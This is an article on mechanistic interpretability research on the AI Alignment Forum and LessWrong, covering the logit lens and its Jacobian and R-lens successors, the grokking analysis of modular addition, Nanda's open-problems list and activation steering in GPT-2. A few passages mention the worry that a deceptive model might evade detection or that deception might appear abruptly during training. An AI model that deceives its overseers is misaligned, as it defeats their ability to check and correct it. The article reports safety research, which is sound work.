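# Mechanistic interpretability research on the AI Alignment Forum

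## The Alignment Forum and the study of neural networks' internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of artificial intelligence, try to work out what computations a neural network performs by examining its weights and internal activity. Weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers choose a design and a training goal, but an automatic process adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and nobody can say how the finished program works.

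Some researchers study neural networks' internals out of scientific curiosity. Others worry that an advanced AI system could pursue aims its makers never intended, and hope to detect this by looking inside. Work to prevent this is called AI alignment. Many alignment researchers discuss their work on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. For several years, a good deal of the research on language models' internals appeared there but not in academic venues.

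### The Forum and LessWrong

LessWrong is a public discussion site about rationality, philosophy and AI. Its team announced a test version of the Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018 and officially opened the site on 29 October, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The new site replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. In their launch announcement on the site, the developers Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference, but they expected a website to give researchers faster and more comprehensive peer review.

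Only members can post and comment on the AI Alignment Forum without review. The Forum had 50 to 100 members at its launch, and *Welcome & FAQ!* gave the same figure in 2021. Working in alignment research is not enough to qualify, and people usually become members only after several existing members are excited by their work. Since August 2021, anyone else can submit a post or comment, which appears on LessWrong immediately and enters a review queue for the Forum. Forum staff promise to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject a submission. The Forum still displayed these rules in late 2026.

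Every Forum post and comment automatically appears on LessWrong, where non-members can reply. A LessWrong post or comment reaches the Forum only if a Forum member promotes it, and its author may then answer comments there. The sites share accounts and a database but keep separate scores for karma, the points users earn from other users' votes.

This selectiveness has annoyed people who worked on interpretability. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a complaint from a researcher who, with Owen Shen, had summarized 70 interpretability papers between August 2020 and April 2021. The survey appeared on the Forum, but the moderators refused to make the researcher a member after what the complaint describes as a long and opaque process. A Forum administrator replied to the post that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people in rounds.

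LessWrong runs a slower filter, the annual review. Each December, its users start reviewing posts that are one to two years old, a process the LessWrong wiki compares to peer review. They spend about two weeks nominating posts, four weeks writing reviews and two weeks voting. The winners appear at the top of both sites' home pages. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (Raemon, 2024) explains that reviews with at least ten karma appear beside the winning post, so upvoted criticism stays attached to it. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (RobertM, 2026), users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024 and chose 50; 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

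The LessWrong Review is a vote on what established users still value, which is a much weaker test than replication. One commenter on RobertM's *The 2024 LessWrong Review* (2025) objected that the process looks for the best posts without trying to falsify any. RobertM, who organised that round, conceded the further difficulty that machine learning experiments may replicate easily and still provide little information about the AI risk questions that prompted them.

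### Inside a small transformer

GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is enough to introduce the field's vocabulary. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its largest version has about 1.6 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) describes GPT-2's structure and runs the model on a passage about the word "plasma". The phrase "when people say plasma" appears near the beginning, "when people say" appears again later, and GPT-2 has to predict the next word.

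GPT-2 first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. It looks up a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, for each token, then passes these vectors through 48 layers in sequence. Any number or vector the network computes in this process is an *activation*. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the input text.

The running vector of 1,600 numbers at each token position is the *residual stream*. Each layer computes a function f(x) of the current vector x and adds the result, so that x becomes x + f(x). Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. After the last layer, GPT-2 multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W, to get one score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities,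 and in this example "plasma" should have the highest probability.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. For example, "plasma" can mean a hot ionised gas or a part of the blood, and GPT-2 may well represent which one a text is about. Researchers often think of a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a list v of 1,600 numbers whose dot product with the activation vector x is high when the property is present and low when it is absent.

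Researchers can check for this information with a *linear probe*. They gather sentences of both kinds, record the residual stream at the word "plasma" after, say, layer 20, and train a simple classifier on the recordings. The classifier multiplies each of the 1,600 numbers in a recording by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If it sorts new sentences correctly, the residual stream contains the information in an accessible form.

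A probe's success does not show that GPT-2 uses the information the probe finds. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, notes on a course page that a probe also needs labels fixed in advance, so researchers find only what they thought to look for. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall that without careful experimental design, many early probing methods seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers usually intervene by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes too.

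A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example in language models continues a repeated pattern, and it could in principle produce the second "plasma". One attention head marks each position with the token that came just before it. At the final "say", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to an earlier position that also followed a "say", finds "plasma" there, and raises that word's score. Saphra and Wiegreffe give a simplified version, in which a model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B", and note that a full explanation would also cover how the model identifies the repeating pattern in the first place.

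### Laboratory papers and an early Forum post

The field's name and founding agenda came from company laboratories. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI, and it first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles about image-recognition networks that he and colleagues published on the site Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output and were then losing credibility.

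Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and began a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, on language models. Its first report, in 2021, defined the field by analogy with a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. The work on induction heads followed in 2022.

Early discussion on the Forum centered on other subjects. Its FAQ recommends four introductory series to newcomers, on topics such as the theory of agents and how to learn human values, and a commenter complained that the list included nothing on interpretability. But in 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published an influential technique, the "logit lens", on the Forum.

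GPT-2 applies the unembedding matrix W only to the last layer's vector, but nostalgebraist also applied it to the intermediate layers' vectors. Computing softmax(W·x) after layer 12 or layer 33, for example, shows which token would rank highest if the network stopped there. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the final prediction often appeared well before the last layer. For a text beginning "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token at an intermediate layer was "oreceptor", while the final prediction was "oregressive". In the plasma example, the right answer appeared only in the very last layers.

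nostalgebraist offered an explanation of why this works at all. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the network has little reason to change the coordinates in which it stores information. The post was also frank that the lens reveals only part of what the activations contain.

nostalgebraist originally concluded, partly from a measure called KL divergence, that GPT-2 discards the input word almost immediately. A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance, and Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested measuring from the input as well. The new plots showed that the network preserved the first "plasma" very well, and nostalgebraist added them to the post with a revised interpretation.

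*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a more serious limitation: the logit lens is unreliable and fails to give plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One reason is that features can drift into different coordinates from layer to layer, which nostalgebraist's explanation had suggested was unlikely. The paper presents a trained replacement built on the same idea. The logit lens is more fairly described as a low-compute tool that other researchers thought worth improving. The Bau Lab page is too generous in calling it the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model, since academics had already been analysing transformers for some time.

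### Two communities and one word

Those academics worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They had published analyses of networks' internals since at least 2016 and had held a dedicated workshop, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018. The Circuits researchers entered this field when they switched from images to text. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the Circuits approach was new in computer vision but continued existing work in NLP, and that culture set the newcomers apart.

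Many newcomers came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that language models could threaten humanity's survival. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 these newcomers shared most of their research on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invite-only workshops. Some in the alignment community argued against formal publication because it might speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know that this parallel community existed.

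When the newcomers began submitting to conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods and ignoring direct precedents. A similar dispute broke out in the comments on Alex Turner's 2023 post about steering language models. One example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what it controls. Neel Nanda, who drew many beginners into the field, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups had used it in 2020. He also classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited it to.

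Such confusion led Saphra and Wiegreffe to distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic". In its strict technical sense, the word covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. In a looser technical sense, it covers any study of a model's internals, including linear probes. People also use the word for anything the newcomers' community produces, regardless of method, and, most broadly, for any interpretability research on AI.

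Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published on the NLP side by 2019, their evidence for the quarrel is largely tweets, and they don't compare the number of forum posts with the number of papers. Their account is still persuasive, partly because it is generous. They credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and observe that NLP researchers adopted the label partly because it brought students, grants and attention.

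By 2026, researchers mostly used "mechanistic interpretability" in its looser technical sense. As laboratories turned towards more practical aims, researchers began to call the original project of reverse-engineering a network "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, to distinguish it from other work under the same name.

### From the logit lens to the R-lens

Forum-style research continued after the field moved into conferences, and later versions of the logit lens show how it now mixes with laboratory work. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They describe it as a refinement of the logit lens. They measure how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer would alter the final layer's vectors at that position and later ones. A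 matrix called the Jacobian describes this effect to a first approximation. Averaging it over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix J for each layer. The lens then computes softmax(W·norm(J·x)), where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. Multiplying by J corrects for the drift in coordinates that had caused problems for the original lens.

LessWrong users tested the method and got mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the plain logit lens, and five further checks did not change the result. The GPT-2 models tested were tiny, so size may explain the disagreement.

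Anthropic's researchers had found the J-lens readouts noisy in roughly the first third of a model's layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* addresses this by changing the rules of the backward pass used to compute the Jacobian. This pass runs from the output towards the input, and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens, for example, treats the rescaling factor in each layer as a constant. Given "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it brings up "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens does not do so until layer 20.

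The R-lens did better on every model tested except the smallest of each type, and its lead grew with model size. The team also deleted the R-lens directions for intermediate concepts, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. On nearly all models, this hurt accuracy more than deleting the J-lens directions did. This test provides causal evidence that a probe alone cannot, although it relied on 30 questions and an AI grader.

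Anthropic adopted the improvement within months. In *Circuits Updates*, the October instalment of the Transformer Circuits thread, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a "J++ lens" that uses the R-lens's backward pass. It also sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and gives little weight to the noisy ones. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor, though they ask readers to treat the update like remarks at a lab meeting.

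They link to the R-lens post on LessWrong, where their own full write-up also appears. The R-lens post has a page on the Alignment Forum too, but posts from either site can appear on the other, so that page does not show where its authors first submitted the post.

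## How a small network learned modular addition, and a list of 200 open problems

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) tried to explain a tiny model completely, whereas the logit lens gives a partial view of a large one. Tom Lieberum helped at the start by reproducing the basic effect and noticing that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic's interpretability team, did the rest and posted the results on the Alignment Forum in August 2022.

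Researchers at OpenAI found that small networks trained on arithmetic first memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, then suddenly succeed on unseen examples much later. They called this *grokking*. Nanda and Lieberum studied this puzzle using addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. Sums that reach 113 start again from 0, so 50 + 100 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

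There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. The network trained on 30% of them and was tested on the rest. It was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it scored each of the 113 possible answers. Training used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it helps. The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). It kept failing on the test pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%.

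### Adding on a circle

Nanda worked out the algorithm from the finished weights, and it surprised him. The network places each number on a circle and adds angles.

An example frequency is k = 14, which gives w = 2π × 14/113. The network's embedding, the table that supplies a vector for each input, turns a number x into cos(wx) and sin(wx), the coordinates of a point on the circle. The number 50 lands at 700/113 of a turn, which is the same point as 22/113 because whole turns make no difference. The number 100 lands at 44/113. The two angles add up to 66/113 of a turn, which is also where 37 lands, because subtracting 113 from 150 removes exactly 14 whole turns.

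To add the angles of x and y, the network needs products:

cos(w(x+y)) = cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy)

sin(w(x+y)) = sin(wx)cos(wy) + cos(wx)sin(wy)

Multiplication is the hard step, because most operations in a transformer only add and rescale. An attention head can multiply, since it weights the vectors it carries by an amount that depends on the input. Neurons can also multiply, though less obviously, by applying a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Nanda and Lieberum point out that ReLU(0.5 + cos(wx) + cos(wy)) is roughly 0.71 + 0.695cos(wx) + 0.695cos(wy) + 0.43cos(wx)cos(wy). So a neuron that receives a sum of cosines outputs their product plus other terms, which cancel when the network combines its neurons.

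Finally, the network scores each candidate answer z by cos(w(x+y−z)), which another identity expands to cos(w(x+y))cos(wz) + sin(w(x+y))sin(wz). The score is highest, at 1, when z is the right answer, here 37. But 29 and 45, the candidates eight places away, score cos(2π/113), only about 0.0015 less, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. Each frequency has a near-tie like this, but with different candidates.

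Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the conference version of the post, explain how the network gets round this. It runs the calculation at five frequencies and adds the results, so that the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. With equal weights, the scores for 50 + 100 would be:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
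|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 29 and 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 21 and 53 (best wrong answers) | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Using five frequencies instead of one increases the correct answer's lead over the next-highest score from 0.0015 to about 2.4. A lead of 10 is enough for near-certainty after softmax. To reach it, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500, while a network with five would have to multiply them by about four. The smaller factor matters when weight decay penalises large weights.

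### The evidence

A Fourier transform rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves. When Nanda applied it to the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them. A network that did not use waves would have spread its strength over all 56. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity.

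Nanda and colleagues then fitted the formula to the network's outputs. A weighted sum of cos(w(x+y−z)) at the five frequencies, with just five adjustable coefficients, explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the test loss, a measure of error, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so much of the unexplained 5% was evidently making the network's predictions worse.

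Deleting parts of the output also showed that the network uses the waves. Deleting the five frequencies made the network do worse than chance, while deleting everything except them reduced its loss by 70%. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies.

### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda knew which frequencies mattered, he could look for them in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues define two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output, and it shows how good the general solution is by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorization and rises as the network comes to depend on those frequencies.

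Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, ordinary training and test loss barely changed, but excluded loss rose steadily and restricted loss began to fall. The circuit was forming, but what the network had memorised still interfered with its answers to unseen pairs. Test performance jumped only in the next phase, up to about epoch 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised material. This counts against an earlier suggestion that a network moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds a general one.

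Computing the measures requires knowing the final frequencies, so nobody could have used them at epoch 5,000 to predict the jump. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no general way to predict one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls grokking the setting where progress measures have been demonstrated most completely, but notes that researchers typically still derive them from the finished mechanism and apply them retrospectively.

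### From toy networks to large ones

The post also had a bolder thesis, marked as speculative, but Nanda was confident of the experimental results. He and Lieberum found sudden improvements, or "phase changes", in four toy tasks even when training data was plentiful. Limiting the data and adding weight decay turned each of these into grokking. For instance, a network trained on 700 examples grokked the addition of five-digit numbers.

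He also suggested that phase changes happen whenever a circuit has several parts that are useless alone. At first, training improves each part slowly while the others are undeveloped, but progress in one part speeds up the rest. A large model's smooth learning curve might then be the sum of thousands of small jumps. In five-digit addition, each digit improved in a separate jump, and researchers at Anthropic had seen induction heads form abruptly in models with up to 13 billion weights. If dangerous abilities such as deception also appeared suddenly, developers might get little warning.

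That is a large extrapolation from four toy tasks and one well-studied circuit. The post itself says that grokking is probably not relevant to large language models, which rarely see the same text twice, and that a complex ability might involve many circuits and so develop gradually. The conference paper moved some of the speculation to an appendix.

Readers of the post mostly asked about the mechanism. One commenter, dsj, argued that phase changes were a by-product of AdamW, the optimiser used to train the network. dsj imagined 100 weights that each memorise one training example, and one weight that captures the general rule. Plain gradient descent would mainly adjust the general-rule weight, because every example pushes on it. AdamW rescales the updates so that all weights move at a similar speed, so the network would first reach a half-memorised solution, which weight decay would later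 shift towards the rule.

In January 2023, dsj withdrew the argument. The same rescaling also evens out the forces that resist weight decay, so nothing would favour the general rule later either. dsj's own small simulation also never grokked. The correction now appears above the original comment.

Daniel Kokotajlo asked why training would strengthen a weak general circuit while memorisation still worked. Nanda replied that the network seemed to weaken its memorisation at the same time, but he had not investigated enough to be confident. Varma and colleagues gave a fuller answer in 2023, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises. They argued that the two circuits compete under weight decay and that the general one is more efficient. They correctly predicted a new effect from this, "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising if training continues on too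 little data.

### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda had also left open why a network settles on some frequencies and not others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a simpler network without attention. It proves that frequencies compete inside each neuron during training, and that the one that starts strongest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the others, so the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. This fits the guess in the post that training amplifies fragments that happen to be present at the start, although the proofs mostly replace ReLU with a squaring function.

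*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) raised a more serious challenge, about the middle of the algorithm. Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas called Nanda's method the Clock and reported a second one, the Pizza, in networks whose attention heads treat all positions equally. At this stage, a Pizza network adds the two points on the circle as vectors rather than multiplying. The sum, (cos(wx) + cos(wy), sin(wx) + sin(wy)), lies along the line halfway between the two angles, and its length depends on the difference between x and y, shrinking to almost nothing when the points are nearly opposite. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the 2023 team also found both circuits in the same network.

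This was bad news for anyone who hoped that similar networks would learn similar circuits, because it meant each new network might need its own explanation. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the difference was an illusion. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks were nearly the same. They also downloaded a "Clock" network from the 2023 study and found the Pizza's flat disc in the inputs to its neurons. They think the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

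*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In networks that had grokked addition modulo 31, the score for the right answer hardly depended on the difference between the two inputs. These networks all scored at least 0.976 on a measure for which the 2023 team had reported 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza. The networks in the two studies differed in design and size, so both findings could be right.

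Little of this affects Nanda's account of the waves at the input or the cosine scores at the output. The dispute over the steps in between is also narrower than the names suggest, because Nanda and Lieberum had already described neurons that receive a plain sum and produce a product from it.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same wave-based algorithm in an older type of network, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to multiplication, which logarithms turn into addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tried to generalise the algorithm to permutations, but another team trained networks under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

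### Nanda's verdict

Nanda assessed the work for LessWrong's annual review in a comment under the grokking post. He was proud that it proved researchers could extract an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but he thought people overrated it. He said the techniques were specific to modular addition and that grokking was fragile, appearing only with the right settings and amount of data. He also thought readers underestimated how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret, and he considered further work on toy algorithms "largely played out". He disagreed with a commenter who called the post some of the most significant alignment work in years.

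Nanda rated its effect on recruitment more highly. The paper collected over 100 citations in less than a year, though he dismissed many as token references, and his Twitter announcement drew 300,000 views. At least one researcher he mentored said the work had brought him into the field. Nanda guessed that less than half of this benefit came from publishing at an academic conference.

### Two hundred problems for beginners

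At the end of 2022, Nanda, in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, made the invitation explicit. This series of Forum posts told newcomers that the field was young, full of easy pickings and open to people without much experience. Nanda graded the problems from A, which a beginner might finish in a few days to two weeks after some preparation, to D, an ambitious idea that still needed planning. Nine posts covered:

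- toy language models
- circuits in real language models
- algorithmic problems
- superposition, the representation of more features than there are neurons
- training dynamics
- techniques and tools
- image models
- reinforcement learning
- the features that language models learn

One problem that follows directly from the grokking work is to reverse-engineer a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers and find out whether it uses anything like the wave algorithm. Another is based on GPT-2, where later attention heads take over the function of certain important heads if a researcher deletes them. Deletion therefore makes the original heads look less important than they are. Nanda asked whether other kinds of head, such as induction heads, also have backups.

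A reader, Jay Bailey, put all the problems into a spreadsheet that people could sort by difficulty. Volunteers could add their contact details to find collaborators, or note existing work so that others would not repeat it. No one seems to have published a count of how many problems people took up or solved. The nine posts drew only nine comments in total on the Alignment Forum, but that is a poor measure of interest, since most beginners could not comment there directly.

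In July 2024 Nanda added a warning to the list that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems, partly because it did not mention sparse autoencoders. He hoped to write a second version one day. The nearest thing to a successor is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a journal review with 29 authors, including Nanda. The review sets priorities for an established field, including its social and technical challenges, while Nanda's list offered exercises and small projects to people who had not yet joined it. Bilal Chughtai, the review's second author, had earlier tried to extend the modular addition work to permutations.

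### Too many recruits?

Nanda also recruited in other ways. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as someone producing resources to build the field, and The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* covers a period when he mentored nine people at once. The interviewer Robert Wiblin said that by 2025 the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda's efforts probably contributed, but the laboratories were also hiring and language models had become famous, and nobody has separated the effects of the three.

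Some people on the forums thought the growth was a mistake. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability might make AI safer and found nearly all of them weak. He doubted that researchers could catch a deceptive model by examining its internals, and he thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other safety work. That December, Ryan Greenblatt and others pressed Nanda on similar doubts in a LessWrong dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Greenblatt mainly worried that existing explanations captured too little of what language models do.

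Nanda conceded part of this, writing in his review of the grokking work that it was plausible that alignment researchers should, at the margin, put less effort into interpretability. He still defended recruitment, arguing that people often suit one area much better than another and that many enter interpretability for reasons unrelated to alignment. If he is right about their motives, recruiting them draws few people away from other safety work. Segerie's complaint applies to recruits who would otherwise have worked on something else in safety, and neither side had figures on how many there were.

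One forum writer also worried that the grokking analysis might eventually help people build more capable models. Nanda answered that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it concerned toy models far from the state of the art. He thought any effect would be indirect. For example, the work might get more people excited about interpretability.

Nanda later moved closer to his critics on the value of complete explanations. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals.

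## Steering a language model by adding vectors to its activations

In 2023, the alignment researcher Alex Turner and his team tried to change a network's behaviour by editing its activations as it ran, without retraining it or first working out its circuits.

The team began with a network of 3.7 million weights that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the team put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

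The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse ignored the cheese most of the time and headed for the top right. A vector from one maze also worked in others. In a follow-up on the AI Alignment Forum, Turner presented a "top-right vector", made by comparing a maze with a copy whose path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse to that corner, and the two vectors also worked when applied together.

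Each vector was effective in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector had little effect, and so did subtracting the top-right vector, so adding or subtracting a vector did not simply raise or lower how strongly the network pursued the corresponding goal.

### "Love" minus "Hate"

In May 2023, the team posted a similar experiment on GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They called the method *activation addition* and the added vector a *steering vector*. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure formally in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, the paper that grew out of the post.

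The user picks two prompts that differ in the desired property, a layer l and a coefficient c. The model runs on both prompts, and the user records the residual stream just before layer l. At each token position i, the steering vector is the difference:

s(i) = h₊(i) − h₋(i)

The model then runs on a third prompt. Just before layer l, the user replaces the residual stream x(i) with x(i) + c·s(i). The remaining layers then run as usual, without any change to the model's weights.

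In the team's best-known example, the two prompts are "Love" and "Hate", the layer is 6, the coefficient is +5 and the third prompt is "I hate you because". GPT-2 splits "Hate" into two tokens but keeps "Love" whole, so the team put a space after "Love" to make the lengths match.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third prompt | start marker | I | hate | you | because |
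| Added, times 5 | start marker | Love | (space) | | |
| Subtracted, times 5 | start marker | H | ate | | |

The start marker has the same activations in every run, because activations at each position in GPT-2 depend only on that position and earlier ones. The subtraction gives zero at position 0, so the edit changes only positions 1 and 2. Attention heads in later layers carry the effect forward to "because", where the model predicts the next word. GPT-2-XL continued "because you're a coward" without the vector and "because you're a wonderful person" with it.

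The team said that most of their examples were the best of three attempts. The one at the top of the post was the best of 30, because they wanted something striking without swearing. They had also tried various prompt pairs until they found some that worked. The examples show that steering is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

Some of the added vectors are much larger than the residual stream they modify. "Anger" minus "Calm", added before layer 20 with coefficient +10, is nearly ten times as large. GPT-2 rescales the stream before each layer, so about ten-elevenths of the later layers' input comes from the vector. To check whether any large disturbance would have a similar effect, the team added random vectors of matching size. These left the text about as coherent as before and made it no angrier, though they changed the next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did.

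### Weddings and perplexity

To get beyond anecdotes, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens.

The team had GPT-4 write essays about the wedding and shipping industries and split the essays into sentences. Before layer 16, they added the activations for " weddings" minus the activations for a space, with coefficient +1. For comparison, they ran the ordinary model with the word "weddings" placed before each sentence. The table gives the perplexity under each condition divided by the ordinary model's perplexity on the sentences alone.

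| | Wedding sentences | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Extra word in the prompt | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The vector made wedding sentences easier to predict and left unrelated sentences almost unchanged, while the extra word made the model 13% worse at predicting unrelated sentences. This is good evidence that the vector does more than add a word to the text. But, as the team noted, it doesn't show that steering beats prompting, because someone who wanted text about weddings wouldn't just put a single word at the front.

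The layer and the coefficient both mattered. Adding the vector before layer 9 also made the model worse at predicting text about shipping. At layer 16, coefficients above +3 began to harm the model's general performance. The team acknowledged that some of their showcase examples used larger coefficients and had probably harmed it too.

They also counted wedding words in the model's completions of "I went up to my friend and said". They generated 100 completions for each of three positions of the vector, this time adding it before layer 6. The completions averaged 0.70 wedding words when they added the vector at the front of the prompt, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. But adding it at the end broke the grammar. The model's top predictions after "said" became words such as "party" and "ceremony", which a reader called Measure recognised as words that naturally follow "wedding".

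Turner and colleagues later generated 200 completions per layer. When they steered at the best layer, over 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% for the unsteered model. Steering improved prediction less on ordinary web pages than on GPT-4's essays. Where about 3% of the words concerned weddings, perplexity fell by about 4%.

### What failed

The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French, but did not find one. Adding the vector for "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced English sentences about an animal called an "appel".

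A commenter then got the smallest GPT-2 to produce French-looking text by adding together dozens of vectors made from sentences that began in English and ended in French. Turner found that the method also partly worked on GPT-2-XL, but he became more sceptical of it because he estimated that the added vectors made up over 90% of the affected residual stream. Neither model could write coherent French even when prompted in French, so the models' own limitations explain part of the failure.

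Another vector came from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". It worked with a coefficient of +4, but +100 made the model produce broken phrases. "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at +2,000, and the team could not explain why the two vectors behaved differently. One reader suggested that the two wedding sentences mean nearly the same thing, since only someone who talks about weddings a lot would bother to deny it. Greatly magnifying the difference between them might then produce something unnatural.

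Small changes could also make a vector ineffective. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the lower-case version had little effect despite being a similar size. A vector meant to make the model shout whenever it mentioned a goose produced gibberish, and the team never managed to give GPT-2-XL a conditional instruction. When they repeated their examples on a 13-billion-weight Llama model, the anger vector failed, as did one that had made GPT-2-XL write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

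The team also reported that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" gave rather unloving text, and recommended always using pairs. A commenter compared the two methods in a blind trial, judging the outputs himself. He rated the text from "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the text from the pair more loving 12 times, and he rated each more coherent 13 times. The team replied that their evidence came from early tests on other prompts, and that they had no experiment to cite. The paper repeats the advice based on a single example. Subtraction may well help in other cases, but nobody in the exchange had shown that it matters for "Love" and "Hate", the most famous pair.

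### What a steering vector shows about concepts

Steering gives causal evidence, unlike a linear probe. If adding a direction reliably makes the model talk about weddings more, then that direction can cause such talk, at least in the contexts the team tested.

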